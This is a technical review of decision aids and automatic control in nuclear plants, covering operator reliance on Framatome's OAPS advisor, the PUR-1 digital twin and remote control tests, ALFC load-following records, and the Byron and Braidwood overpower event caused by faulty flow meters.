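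*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several tests for excessive reliance, and they can disagree. Suppose that in this example every wrong decision the operator made after seeing wrong advice came from following it, and that the operator rejected right advice once. The operator then accepted 97 recommendations from an aid that was right 90 times, which is excessive under one test. Under another, reliance is excessive if people accept wrong advice more often than right advice. The operator accepted 80% of the wrong advice and 99% of the right advice, so reliance was not excessive by that standard.

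Advice from OAPS is also rarely completely right or completely wrong. Most operators would probably notice a recommendation to add boron when xenon is rising and the core needs dilution. A recommendation to dilute by half the required amount is harder to spot. In the illustrative core from earlier, removing 18 ppm of boron in the first hour instead of 36 moves the axial offset by 1.8 points, well within the 5-point limit. The operator could accept the advice and catch the mistake later by watching the axial offset. An experiment on OAPS should therefore measure both how often operators reject a wrong dose and how long they take to notice its effects.

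None of the nuclear studies described here deliberately gave licensed operators wrong advice and counted how often they followed it. The central question about human supervision of a system like OAPS, how often operators would follow its advice when it is wrong, therefore remains open.

### Whether explanations help people reject bad advice

An explanation can show how a system works internally or why it made a particular recommendation. An explanation of how OAPS works might show its equations, cost function and search progress. An explanation of a recommendation to dilute might be a message that xenon will rise for four hours and that, without dilution, the axial offset will reach its limit at 16:10.

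The term "seeing-through transparency" is confusing because Bye uses it for explanations of a system's reasons or function, while Skraaning and colleagues use it for automation that works invisibly in the background. Bye thinks the inner workings of AI are probably impossible to explain formally, but that AI systems may still be able to give reasons. The physics model in OAPS can be inspected, but a busy operator would gain little from reading its equations.

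For opaque systems, Skraaning and colleagues suggest giving the operator a simplified rationale that is sufficient to justify the system's decisions, without a full account of how it works. They call this "attainable comprehension".

Several experiments support the use of explanations. In van de Merwe and colleagues' review, people judging a system's proposals accepted more correct ones and rejected more incorrect ones when the system disclosed more about its reasoning and predictions. A similar study found a higher share of correct responses with more disclosure. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, also found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent. Letting people choose how much information to see gave no improvement over a fixed setting.

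In the third Halden experiment, however, more information led operators to detect fewer deviations. One study in the review also found that people responded to proposals more slowly when they had more information. Skraaning and colleagues examined the leading design model for transparency, which adds information in three stages: the system's plan, its reasons, and its predictions with their uncertainty. They found that designers had applied the stages inconsistently, that the benefits for situation awareness were weak, and that the experiments did not validate the model.

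Explanations seem to help most when people have a specific proposal to judge and enough time to read the reasons. OAPS meets these conditions fairly well, since its prompts come ten minutes apart. However, most of the favorable studies used military or aviation tasks and non-expert participants.

An explanation also helps only if it includes information that can reveal an error in the advice. If OAPS overestimates the xenon, its recommendation, forecast and stated reason will agree because they all rest on the same overestimate. A fluent explanation could then make the bad advice more convincing. A comparison with independent evidence would help operators more. For example, the screen could show the forecast from an hour ago next to the instrument readings taken since. Dupré and Grossetête do not mention old forecasts, written reasons or error ranges among the OAPS displays.

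In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, faulty sensors caused an automatic system to push the aircraft's nose down. The flight manual did not mention this system, and Skraaning and colleagues argue that pilots needed to see what it was doing. OAPS could also receive a faulty reading, but it shows its advice and leaves the action to the operator. The accidents are therefore a strong argument against hidden automation but weaker evidence that detailed explanations improve advice.

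### Presenting a diagnosis

Diagnostic aids face a similar problem, and operators often have less time to think. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a display for an AI system that identifies faults. Cho and Lee, of South Korea's Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology, based the design on the steps operators take between an alarm and the choice of a procedure, and worked out what information operators need at each step.

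The display always shows the most likely diagnosis and whether plant readings meet the entry conditions of the matching procedure. On request, the operator can see:

- other possible diagnoses, with the system's confidence in each;
- the measurements that contributed most to the diagnosis, and their trends;
- detailed checks for faulty instruments;
- an estimate of the time left before an automatic shutdown.

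The entry conditions let the operator compare actual readings with values written into the procedure, a check that does not depend entirely on the AI. The instrument checks matter for the same reason. Cho and Lee note that diagnostic models can be sensitive to faulty signals and unpredictable in situations outside their training data.

A yellow panel presents one diagnosis prominently and shows the alternatives only after the operator selects it, so an operator under pressure may never look at them. Showing all candidates from the start would encourage comparison but take longer to read. Cho and Lee cover only design and implementation and do not test which arrangement leads to better decisions.

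A suitable test would give several crews the same faults but show the AI's alternatives to only some of them. In a few runs, the AI's first choice would be wrong and its second choice right. Researchers could count how many crews entered the wrong procedure and measure how long the others took to find the right one.

### Loss of skill, rare errors and real stakes

Operators who follow good advice for years may lose the ability to work without it. With OAPS, they could lose the skill of judging a dose of boron or water before its effect appears on the instruments. Bye asks whether people can still intervene after long periods of monitoring, and whether a generation that has only reviewed a machine's work will be able to review it well. A reliable system makes the problem worse, since operators have fewer reasons to check and fewer chances to practice.

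Bye's self-described "wild idea" is to mix good and bad advice at random to keep operators alert. This would be an easy way to practice rejecting advice in a training simulator, but in a working plant it would introduce errors on purpose and could teach operators to distrust a useful aid. Regularly practicing power changes in the simulator with OAPS switched off seems a safer way to preserve the skill.

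Experiments lasting hours or days cannot measure a loss that takes years, and their results can even mostly reflect improvement. Le Blanc and colleagues' participants were still improving on the fourth day, when they averaged 8.1 seconds out of range after a fault, down from 15.1 on the first.

Rare errors are also hard to study in a simulator. If one OAPS prompt in 1,000 is seriously wrong, a two-hour session with about 12 prompts has about a 1% chance of including such an error. Researchers therefore have to insert one, which raises the error rate to one in 12, more than 80 times the assumed rate in normal use. Participants who have seen one error, or who suspect that researchers are testing them, are likely to check prompts more carefully than they would after months of good advice.

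The best way to preserve surprise is to give each crew only one wrong recommendation, late in a long trial. But each crew then provides only one observation, so the experiment needs many crews. If every crew catches its error, it takes 29 crews to show with 95% confidence that crews catch at least 90% of such errors. Showing with the same confidence that they catch at least 99% takes 299 crews.

Decisions made in a simulator also have no real consequences. A crew at a working plant may feel pressure to complete a power change requested by the grid dispatcher, and may therefore accept advice it would otherwise question. Responsibility for a real reactor could equally make operators more careful. Even a trial in a realistic simulator cannot show which effect is stronger.

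## Tests on research reactors and test loops

Research reactors let engineers test control software against real sensor noise, lost messages and model errors at very low power, where a mistake has small consequences.

### Remote control of PUR-1

Researchers from Idaho National Laboratory, Purdue University and the University of Illinois used computers in Idaho to adjust the power of PUR-1, Purdue's reactor in Indiana, according to the laboratory's July press release, *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026). The third site was a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia.

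PUR-1 is rated at 12 kW of heat and usually ran at 1 kW in 2019, according to POWER Magazine's *Fully Digital Nuclear I&C Upgrade Gets 'Unprecedented' NRC License*. A large power reactor produces around 3,000 MW of heat, about 250,000 times PUR-1's rating. PUR-1 is attractive for its instrumentation. According to Purdue University's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026), it is the only reactor in the United States licensed for entirely digital instrumentation and control, so researchers can read its measurements in real time from another building.

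The team first used a digital control loop that adjusted the power automatically. It then made the loop more autonomous with a reinforcement learning model, a controller trained by trial and error. In both stages, software calculated the movements of an auxiliary control rod and sent them to the reactor. Nobody at Purdue moved a control rod by hand during the automatic adjustments. The reactor's own safety systems could override the experiment at any time.

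Idaho National Laboratory describes the task as reducing small fluctuations and keeping the power steady, which is easier than following a schedule down to half power and back. The press release does not give the date of the test, the size of the power changes, the delay between the sites or the effect of the rod on the reactor. It also does not compare the learned controller with the ordinary control loop, so it shows that reinforcement learning can run on a real reactor but not that it improved control.

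The laboratory calls the experiment a first, while Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, calls it a first for the United States.

### The auxiliary rod

*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, August 2026) describes an auxiliary rod that fits the laboratory's account, though the paper does not cover the three-site test. The rod consists of indium foils in a sealed plastic container on an aluminum arm that a motor raises and lowers. The Purdue team finished installing and testing it in May 2023, according to *AI ML for a Digital Twin of the Purdue Reactor PUR 1* (Tsoukalas, 2023).

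The rod's reactivity worth is the amount by which moving it changes the reactivity of the core. To measure it, the team moved the rod in small steps and recorded how quickly the neutron population changed, while an operator compensated for each step. The in-hour equation converts the rate of change into reactivity:

$$\rho = \frac{l}{T} + \sum_{i=1}^{6} \frac{\beta_i}{1 + \lambda_i T}$$

T is the reactor period, the time in which power grows by a factor of about 2.7, and l is the average lifetime of a neutron released immediately by fission. The sum covers delayed neutrons, which appear seconds to minutes later as fission products decay. Engineers sort them into six groups, each with a share β of all neutrons and a decay constant λ. Theos and colleagues publish the rod's worth as a curve without stating a total. Once the rod is more than 30 cm up, moving it further changes the neutron population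 so little that detector noise makes the worth hard to measure.

Suppose that the rod adds 10 pcm of reactivity. With the delayed-neutron data for PUR-1, the equation gives a period of about 800 seconds. After an initial jump of about 1%, power would rise by about 8% a minute, or 0.13% a second, so a delay of one second would do little harm. But power would keep rising until something offset the added reactivity, because a reactor this small heats up too little to limit its own power quickly. The controller therefore has to keep correcting, though it has plenty of time for each correction.

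### A one-way shadow and a two-way twin

Engineers distinguish three kinds of computer model by how data flow between the model and the plant. People update a digital model by hand. A digital shadow receives live measurements automatically but sends nothing back. A digital twin in the strict sense also sends information or commands back to the plant. A forecasting program that reads a plant's instruments and displays advice is therefore a digital shadow, and its advice affects the plant only if an operator follows it.

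PUR-1 combines the two arrangements. Measurements leave the reactor's control system through a data diode, a device that lets data pass in only one direction, so the computer model shadows the reactor but cannot send commands to its control system. Commands can go only to a separate testbed in the reactor pool, which has its own controller and moves the auxiliary rod. The reactor's detectors measure the rod's effect on the neutrons, and the new measurements reach the model.

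With this design, a software error or an attacker who takes over the connection can move the auxiliary rod but not the three control rods that operate the reactor. The design also limits the experiment to changes small enough for the auxiliary rod to make.

The Purdue team has also built a controller that chooses actions for the rod. Chatzidakis (2026) describes its steps:

1. Classify the reactor's current state, for example as start-up or constant power, and look for abnormal signals.
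2. Use fixed rules to narrow the list of permitted actions.
3. Forecast the result of each remaining action with a transformer network.
4. Reject actions whose forecasts break a safety constraint, score the others with graded if-then rules, and choose the action with the highest score.

OAPS and Purdue's controller both forecast the effects of possible actions, score the actions and reject some of them. OAPS refines a sequence of actions over many rounds, while Purdue's controller chooses from a short list set by rules. Choosing from a list is quicker and easier to inspect, but the rules may leave out a better action. The Purdue team has tested its controller on load following and with false sensor signals.

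### Accuracy

The PUR-1 twin combines detailed simulations of neutron behavior and pool temperature, a simpler model of how power changes over time, and fast surrogate models trained on the detailed neutron simulations. Theos and colleagues compared these models with measurements and with each other.

| Prediction | Compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron flux, detailed simulation | Radioactivity of more than 60 gold foils placed at the edge of the core | 6.75% |
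| Pool temperature, detailed simulation | Earlier pool measurements | 1.37% |
| Reactor power, simple time-dependent model | Recorded power from start-up to shutdown | 6.89% |
| Neutron flux, surrogate | Detailed simulation | 3.62% |
| Neutron flux, surrogate | Gold foils | 17.81% |
| Reactor power, complete twin | Measurements over a full operating cycle | 9.2% |

The temperature result looks the best but is the least informative. In the earlier measurements, the water near the surface started at 26.2 °C and warmed by only about 1 °C in five hours. Assuming no warming would have given an average error of about 1.9%, so an error of 1.37% is a small improvement.

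The two results for the neutron-flux surrogate show why comparison with real measurements matters. Averaged over the whole core, the network's predictions are close to the simulation it was trained on, although its error reaches 70% where the flux is low. Its average error at the foils is nearly five times the whole-core average. The foils are near the edge of the core, and the network is least accurate near boundaries and control rods.

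In the test behind the last result in the table, the operators took PUR-1 from zero to 10% power, then to 65% and back to zero, and repeated the cycle. The twin narrowly met the target of more than 90% accuracy that Theos and colleagues had set. They attribute its error mainly to inaccuracies in the measured worth of the control rods. The average percentage error may also overstate the problem, because a small absolute error becomes a large percentage when power is close to zero. Even so, a model with errors of this size cannot hold power steady to within 1% unless new measurements keep correcting it.

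The target forecasting horizon was 10 seconds. Temperature forecasts extend further ahead, but each takes about 100 seconds to calculate, so part of the forecast is already in the past when it is finished. If an operator acts during the calculation, the program has to start again.

### Delays, lost messages and false alarms

The digital twin has to complete each update within a second to track the reactor in real time. In tests at PUR-1, sending up to 2,000 encrypted signals took about 390 milliseconds, which left about 610 for calculation and display. The models for power and the multiplication factor finished in time. Drawing the three-dimensional picture of the neutron flux sometimes took too long, but the underlying calculation was ready for other programs to use.

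Those figures apply to information on its way to an operator. A command also has to travel back:

$$t_{total} = t_{to\,model} + t_{calculation} + t_{to\,rod}$$

If the return trip also took 390 milliseconds, only 220 milliseconds would remain for calculation. These measurements come from links at Purdue, and a route through Virginia and Idaho could take longer.

Messages can also fail to arrive. A Kalman filter is an estimator that normally corrects its predictions with each new measurement. If measurements are missing, it continues with its predictions alone. The twin can give these estimates to the controller until the signal returns, but they depend more on the model as the gap gets longer.

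The same filter can detect suspicious data by comparing the gap between prediction and measurement with the gap that normal noise would produce. In an example from Theos and colleagues, normal data would exceed the threshold 5% of the time, which at one check a second would mean about 180 false alarms an hour. They therefore add a margin to the threshold. They can also look at how often alarms occur over a period, which helps to distinguish a brief change of power setting from a lasting fault.

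Some of the team's difficulties would not have appeared in a simulation. The ultrasonic sensor that measured the auxiliary rod's position picked up reflections from nearby objects and sometimes gave very inaccurate readings, so the researchers moved the sensor and its target and averaged successive readings. Averaging reduces noise but also makes a controller slower to detect real movement.

Computing time was another problem. Each detailed neutron simulation took about two hours at first, and training the surrogate required 2,500 of them, which would have taken nearly seven months of continuous running on one system. The team found the point at which simulating more particles hardly improved the answer, and so cut each run to about 18 minutes and the total to about a month. The researchers also concluded that engineers need to test the model again when the reactor moves outside the conditions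 in the training data, even if they checked it before use, and retrain it if necessary.

### Diagnosing a faulty sensor

Programs that learn to recognize faults need examples of faults, and well-run reactors produce few. Chatzidakis notes that the amount of abnormal data can limit how well these programs perform. PRO-AID, a diagnostic program from Argonne National Laboratory, relies on physics instead. It checks whether readings satisfy balances such as conservation of mass and energy, then uses automated reasoning to find the fault that would explain the pattern of failed checks.

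A simplified, invented example shows how this works. Liquid sodium flows past two flow meters and then through an electric heater, with thermometers on both sides of the heater. The heat balance is

$$Q = F\,c\,(T_{out} - T_{in})$$

where Q is the heater's power, F is the flow and c is the heat capacity of sodium, about 1.27 kJ per kilogram per degree. The heater supplies 63.5 kW and the sodium warms by 50 °C, so the flow should be 1 kg/s. The second meter reads 1 kg/s, but the first reads 1.2. The program can make three checks, and each possible fault produces a pattern.

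| Possible fault | Do the meters agree? | Heat balance using the first meter | Heat balance using the second meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First meter wrong | No | Fails | Holds |
| Second meter wrong | No | Holds | Fails |
| One thermometer wrong | Yes | Fails | Fails |
| Leak between the meters | No | Fails | Holds |

The readings rule out the second meter and the thermometers as single causes. A faulty first meter and a leak give the same pattern, but a further measurement, such as the level in the sodium tank, could distinguish them. The method works without recorded examples of either fault, but it needs enough sensors for different faults to produce different patterns.

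At a sodium test loop, PRO-AID traced an abnormal reading to a faulty sensor. Without that diagnosis, operators might have stopped a healthy pump or looked for a leak that did not exist. Argonne has combined the program with a language model that explains the diagnosis in ordinary language and answers questions about it. The diagnosis still comes from the physical balances and the reasoning program, so a mistake by the language model would not change it but could still mislead an operator.

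The PUR-1 twin also has a language-model assistant, which searches operating logs, technical specifications, procedures and live data. It displays each answer with the passages it found and a record of its reasoning steps. The passages are the more useful check because the same model generates both the answer and the reasoning. AROMA-GPT, from Texas A&M University, also connects a language-model assistant to a digital twin.

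### Earlier and parallel projects

Digital twins that recommend actions predate the PUR-1 experiment. The Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC), led by North Carolina State University, combined diagnosis, forecasting and a choice of actions. Its developers tested it on a simulation of EBR-II, a sodium-cooled experimental reactor in Idaho that shut down in 1994. Theos and colleagues set twelve requirements for a nuclear digital twin and credit NAMAC with meeting five, including forecasting and explainability. The requirements they consider unmet include live data collection, synchronization with a reactor and two-way communication.

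Idaho State University also has a digital twin of a real reactor, its AGN-201 research reactor. The twin runs in near real time and is used to detect abnormal behavior, although Purdue University quotes the head of its nuclear engineering school as calling Purdue the only university with a twin of a "true nuclear reactor" whose signals researchers can use. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) traces the technology behind the July experiment to work that Idaho National Laboratory and Idaho State demonstrated in 2023.

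Shanghai Jiao Tong University has developed a digital twin for space reactors. Theos and colleagues credit it with synchronization and accuracy but not two-way communication. The University of Texas at Austin has built a digital twin of its TRIGA research reactor for monitoring and prediction.

### From a small reactor to a large one

PUR-1 lacks most of the physics that makes a power change at a pressurized water reactor difficult, and xenon is the clearest example. If the neutron flux in a small reactor were a thousandth of that in the large core of the earlier worked example, the same equations would give a xenon level of about 0.5 at full power, compared with 100 in the large core. If the small reactor's power were then halved, the level would fall gradually to about 0.25 without a peak, whereas xenon in the large core rose by 28 units in four hours after the same cut.

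Temperature has little influence either. PUR-1 has no turbine drawing steam and no target temperature that changes with power, and natural circulation cools it in a large pool. Operators control it with rods alone, so there is no boron to mix or dilute.

The shape of the power distribution also matters less in a small core. The PUR-1 power model treats the core as a single point and still comes within 7% of the measured power on average. Such a model does not distinguish the top half of the core from the bottom half, so it cannot represent the axial offset.

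Testing a program on ten-second forecasts also does not show whether it can prepare for xenon that accumulates over hours. In their October model, Beja-Battais and colleagues found that brief power fluctuations barely affect iodine and xenon within half an hour. A controller could therefore smooth out every small fluctuation, as the one at PUR-1 did, without learning anything about managing xenon.

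The results for communications and data handling should transfer better to larger reactors. Noisy sensors, lost messages and encryption delays occur in reactors of any size, and the PUR-1 tests show that software can handle at least some of them on real equipment. The separate auxiliary rod is harder to copy in a large plant. It is safe to experiment with because it has little effect on the core, but a rod that weak could not control a large plant's power changes.

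PRO-AID's method depends less on plant size, because mass and energy balances hold in a power station as they do in a test loop. But a power station has many more components, and more faults that could produce the same pattern. Before relying on PRO-AID there, engineers would need to work out which faults they can distinguish using the plant's existing sensors.

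## Operating records of automatic control and computed aids in power plants

Software has managed xenon and the axial distribution of power at large commercial reactors since 2008. Framatome's Advanced Load Following Control (ALFC) automatically moves the control rods and injects boric acid or fresh water. This closed-loop system uses physical balances rather than a trained network. Its operating record can show whether a calculated xenon forecast works in a real plant, but it provides little evidence of how operators respond to advice.

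### Automatic load following in Germany and Switzerland

Five plants have installed the full system. The installation dates come from a Nuclear Engineering International article by two engineers, one at Areva (whose reactor business is now Framatome) and one at the Isar 2 plant.

| Plant | ALFC installed | Plant closed |
|---|---|---|
| Philippsburg 2, Germany | 2008 | End of 2019 |
| Isar 2, Germany | 2014 | April 2023 |
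| Brokdorf, Germany | 2015 | End of 2021 |
| Grohnde, Germany | 2015 | End of 2021 |
| Gösgen, Switzerland | 2017 | No |

Germany has closed all its nuclear plants, so Gösgen is the only one of the five that can still add operating experience to this record. Framatome's *Advanced Load Following Control for Non-Baseload Operation of Pressurized Water Reactors* (2019) also lists a Dutch plant that has part of the system.

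Nuclear Engineering International reports that ALFC varies Gösgen's output between 50% and 100% of capacity, at up to 30 MW a minute, "without interaction of the operator". For a plant of about 1,000 MW, that is 3% of capacity a minute. TAB, the German parliament's technology-assessment office, gives the same rate for lignite-fired power stations and 6% for combined-cycle gas plants. Installing ALFC upgraded the reactor control software but did not replace the protection system. World Nuclear News' *Framatome awarded further contract at Swiss plant* reports that Gösgen renewed the protection system separately in 2022 and gave its important functions a hardwired backup of a different design.

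Operators at the German plants could hand part of the control to the grid dispatcher. They set a permitted power range and ramp rate and switched the mode on, and the dispatcher then moved the power target remotely within that range. Over one month in 2014, the dispatcher varied Isar 2's output within a band of almost 600 MW, about 40% of its capacity.

ALFC calculates the xenon in the top and bottom halves of the core separately and moves the rods to keep the axial power distribution nearly constant. This suppresses xenon oscillations before they grow. ALFC also calculates how much boric acid or fresh water the core needs, allowing for the delay in the injection circuit.

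In July 2017, Isar 2 added a predictor. At part load, the predictor continually calculates whether the reactor could return to full power if the dispatcher requested the fastest permitted ramp. It adds up everything that would raise or lower the reactivity on the way. In a test in August 2017, the plant went from full power to 47%, stayed there for six hours and returned at 2.1% a minute, which takes about 25 minutes. The predictor calculated this balance just before the return:

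| Change on the way to full power | Reactivity (pcm) |
|---|---|
| Withdrawing the D bank, the rods that follow power | +757 |
| Withdrawing the L bank, the rods that shape the power distribution | +184 |
| Burning off xenon during the ramp | +94 |
| Heating the fuel | −782 |
| Raising the average coolant temperature by 4.8 °C | −202 |

These figures add up to +51 pcm. The engineers give 56, and rounding may explain the difference. Because the total was slightly positive, the plant could reach full power by moving the rods, with almost no change in boron. If the total is negative, ALFC checks whether an injection during the ramp could make up the shortfall. If it could not, ALFC starts injecting in advance, and it alerts the operator if that is still not enough.

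The predictor and OAPS both forecast xenon from the core's recent history. The predictor tests one demanding case, an immediate return to full power, while OAPS compares many possible sequences of actions. Operators can also switch off the predictor's automatic influence and use it as an advisor, with its display showing proposed changes for them to make by hand. This advisory mode is the closest documented equivalent of OAPS in a commercial control room, but the two engineers do not report how often operators used it or whether its proposals were good.

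### What the plants reported

The fullest account of experience at these plants is Salnikova's (2023) *Survey on operational experiences of NPPs in a transitioning energy system*, written for the Swedish research organization Energiforsk. It covers ten German plants but is based on only four interviews, all with senior managers. Salnikova works for Framatome, whose staff moderated the interviews and added information about the company's own products. However, outside experts from Nordic plants and safety authorities reviewed the draft.

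The interview about Isar 2 is the most relevant. The two managers interviewed reported that fully automatic operation reduced the burden on operators and the likelihood of human error, and that more flexible operation had no effect on the number of "internal events" at the plant. The survey includes no workload ratings or event counts. Both managers had held senior positions while the utility developed and tested ALFC, and no control room operator gave a separate account.

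They report that some control rod drives exceeded the one million movements they were designed for, but the manufacturer and the authorities judged that the drives could stay in use under observation. In the first year of more flexible operation, the plant sprayed water into the pressurizer, the vessel that controls coolant pressure, about 1,600 times, ten times as often as in earlier years. Engineers changed the controls to spread the thermal stress over more nozzles. The plant also shortened the maintenance interval for some valve drives from six years to four.

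These figures measure the effects of load following, and the software's contribution is hard to isolate. ALFC probably reduced the stress of each power change, because it was designed to avoid unnecessary injections. But it also made frequent changes practical and profitable. Payments for grid services covered the cost of the software upgrades at three plants within a year.

The managers also described limits on automation. Crews still needed simulator training for faults during a ramp, such as a feedwater valve sticking unnoticed. Operators had to be able to withdraw the plant from grid services whenever they had doubts. Staff could not understand why the dispatcher sometimes requested a deep power cut followed shortly by a steep increase, and they failed to negotiate a change. The plant was by then using ramps of up to 20 MW a minute, half the 40 MW a minute that Framatome advertises.

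The Isar 2 managers had seen no fuel problems during load following, but in February 2017 inspectors at Brokdorf found unusually thick oxide layers on fuel rods, and the plant stayed off the grid for months. The state regulator blamed a combination of the cladding material, a power increase approved in 2006 and frequent, rapid load changes. Clean Energy Wire's *German nuclear damage shows atomic and renewable power are unhappy bedfellows* (2017) lists the same causes. Germany's Reactor Safety Commission (RSK) was still dealing with the matter three years later in *Erhöhte Oxidschichtdicken im oberen Bereich von Brennstäben mit M5-Hüllrohren* (2020), a recommendation on oxide in the upper part of the rods.

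Brokdorf had installed ALFC in 2015, but no source attributes the corrosion to the software. The engineers' list of limits that ALFC keeps within covers overheating, accident conditions and mechanical stress on the cladding, but not slow corrosion, so a controller that kept every listed quantity in range would not have detected it.

### Whether any plant uses OAPS

Framatome has not publicly named a plant that uses OAPS. Its 2024 OAPS leaflet lists four reactors in Germany, one in Switzerland and one in Spain as references for "I&C flexible operation solutions", a wider group of products, so a listed reactor may not use OAPS. The numbers of German and Swiss reactors match those of the plants with ALFC, and all four German reactors had closed by the time Framatome published the leaflet.

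The Spanish reactor could be Trillo, which has the same German design lineage as the ALFC plants, but Framatome does not identify the reactor or the product. Neither the 2025 poster by Berland and colleagues nor Framatome's product page, *OAPS real time predictive system for flexible operation*, names a plant where OAPS is installed. The public evidence for OAPS therefore goes no further than the simulator trials, although a plant could be using it without having announced it.

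### Other computed aids in service

AI is spreading faster in work away from the reactor controls. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon made its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) available across the US nuclear fleet, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). One part of NIVA answers questions using regulatory guides and industry standards, and another searches reports of past events by meaning as well as by keyword. Constellation, which operates 21 reactors, was among the companies in its six-month pilot. Diablo Canyon in California had installed an earlier Atomic Canyon product in 2024.

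These assistants retrieve documents and do not recommend rod movements or boron doses. A wrong answer could still mislead an engineer writing a procedure, but a colleague usually has time to check it. Atomic Canyon also plans to pilot a troubleshooting assistant, which would be closer to operating decisions. The launch shows that US plants can obtain such tools, but it is unclear how many people rely on them.

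Framatome told World Nuclear News that more than 60 nuclear plants use diagnostic software from the French company Metroscope. The software finds faults by comparing a plant with a digital twin. Framatome is a business partner of Metroscope, and its figure does not show whether control room operators see the results or act on them.

The evidence from China and South Korea is at an earlier stage. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Bang and Kim reported that their programs for choosing rod positions had guided a working crew.

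### Byron and Braidwood: three years above the licensed power

Event reports are better evidence of what happens when operators act on a wrong computed value. The most instructive case concerns reactor power at the Byron and Braidwood stations in Illinois, which have two reactors each.

Operators need an accurate figure for reactor power to stay within the plant's license. They calculate it from the heat carried away by the steam generators:

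$$P_{calc} = C_f\,F_v\,(h_{steam} - h_{water})$$

Here F_v is the feedwater flow measured by a venturi, a narrowed section of pipe, and the h terms are the heat content per kilogram of steam and feedwater. Deposits can make a venturi read too high. The calculated power is then too high as well, so the plant produces less than its license allows. The owner, Exelon, therefore added ultrasonic meters, which timed eddies in the water passing between two beams. The correction factor C_f was the ultrasonic flow divided by the venturi flow.

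At Byron, the ultrasonic flow was too low, so the calculated power was too low as well. Operators raised the reactor's power until the calculated value reached 100%. A later test showed that the venturis had been accurate, so C_f should have been 1. The actual power was then

$$\frac{P_{actual}}{P_{calc}} = \frac{1}{C_f}$$

so a correction factor of 0.974 would put the reactor at about 102.6% of its licensed power. Exelon's *Licensed Maximum Power Level Exceeded* (2004) gives worst cases of 102.62% for Unit 1 and 101.88% for Unit 2. At Unit 1, the excess was about 94 MW of heat.

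The overpower condition may have existed from May 2000 until August 2003. An early clue was that Byron produced more power than Braidwood, although the units were identical and used the same kind of meter, as Exelon's chief nuclear officer told employees in a memo (Crane, 2004, *INPO Classifies Overpower Condition as Significant*). Exelon, the vendor and independent experts investigated the difference several times. In March 2002, one review concluded that the meters worked as designed, according to a chronology Exelon presented to the NRC.

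In January 2003, the NRC wrote to Exelon that Byron 1 might be exceeding its licensed power. Exelon's *Byron Station, Unit 1, Licensed Thermal Power Limit Verification* (2003) acknowledges this concern. Exelon replied that the unit was within its limit, but it began a wider test program in March. In August, engineers compared the flow in the main feedwater pipe with the sum of the flows in its four branches. The two differed by 1.572%, more than twice the permitted 0.70%. Both stations eventually stopped using the meters.

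This test understated the problem because it compared ultrasonic meters with one another. Exelon initially told the NRC that Unit 2 had exceeded its limit by about 0.6%. Engineers later measured the flow independently with a radioactive tracer and found that the meter on the main pipe also read too low, which tripled the estimate for Unit 2 to 1.88%. Exelon later concluded that all four reactors had exceeded their licensed power, including Braidwood 1, which had passed the comparison test in May 2003.

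Exelon first blamed the error on pressure pulses in the feedwater that interfered with the ultrasonic signal. After the tracer test, it called that explanation incomplete. It also admitted to "a lack of questioning attitude" and to not using a diagnostic tool that could have revealed the noise. The company may have accepted the error more easily because it had hoped the meters would recover lost output, and the error was in that direction.

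US rules require many plants to analyze loss-of-coolant accidents as if the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power. Byron 1 exceeded that level, so its safety depended on further margins in the analyses. Westinghouse and Exelon evaluated the accidents at 102.62% power plus a 2% measurement uncertainty and found that the plant still met every acceptance criterion.

The NRC rated the violation as having "very low safety significance" because the fuel cladding had not degraded, but found that Exelon had "missed several opportunities" to discover the violation. King (2006) reproduces the finding in an internal NRC email, *Leading Edge Flow Measurement (LEFM) OpE search info*. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, classified the overpower at Byron 1 as a "significant event", a category for events that could appreciably reduce safety or reliability.

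Byron's operators had full authority over the reactor, and the protection system was separate from the faulty calculation. The error was still not discovered early, because the wrong value looked normal and the reactor never came close enough to a safety limit to trigger a shutdown. A small, steady bias in a measurement that OAPS uses could remain hidden for the same reasons.

### How far the meter problem spread

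In September 2003, the meter's suppliers told customers that they believed the interference was unique to the affected plants. NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004) counted 30 US reactors using the same model. Seventeen, including the four in Illinois, used it to recover lost output, and the others used it to justify a higher licensed power. The internal NRC staff note *SRXB Hot Topics* (2007) later attributed overpower at six plants to the meter.

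The NRC (2007) then suspended its approval of the method for new uses. One of its objections was that the supplier assumed a laboratory calibration would remain valid in a plant's pipes. Engineers make a similar assumption when they expect an advisor tuned on a simulator to remain accurate in a plant.

Fort Calhoun in Nebraska avoided the problem. In January 2004, the NRC allowed the plant to raise its thermal power from 1,500 to 1,524 MW based on the meter's accuracy. Westinghouse then warned the owner that the meter might not be accurate enough. In May, before using any of the increase, the owner asked the NRC to restore the old limit, and the NRC agreed a week later, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

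River Bend in Louisiana reported a related failure in May 2003. After staff installed a new ultrasonic meter, a review of flow data indicated that an error in the old meter might have let the reactor exceed its licensed power during the previous operating cycle. NRC's *Event Notification Report for May 12, 2003* (2003) records that the plant was still calculating the size of the excess. The old meter was no longer in use, so the error did not affect operation at the time of the report. As at Byron, a comparison of measurements revealed the error, which no alarm or operator had caught while it was happening.

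### How much a quiet record proves

Before the NRC's letter of January 2003, Byron's event record would have suggested that the ultrasonic meters worked well. Exelon had reported one related case, in 2001, when staff misused the system by mistake and both units exceeded their limit by 0.12%. The larger error had probably been present for most of that time. A lack of reported events is reassuring only if someone has independently checked the software's inputs and outputs.

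The ALFC record is also short. The five plants accumulated a little over 40 calendar years with the system, including outages. Suppose that none of them had a serious event caused by the software, which no source establishes. With 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as

$$\frac{3}{40} \approx 0.075 \text{ per reactor-year}$$

or about one event every 13 years at each reactor. The predictor has less than six years of documented use at Isar 2, where the same calculation allows an event about every two years. OAPS has no documented operating time in a commercial plant.

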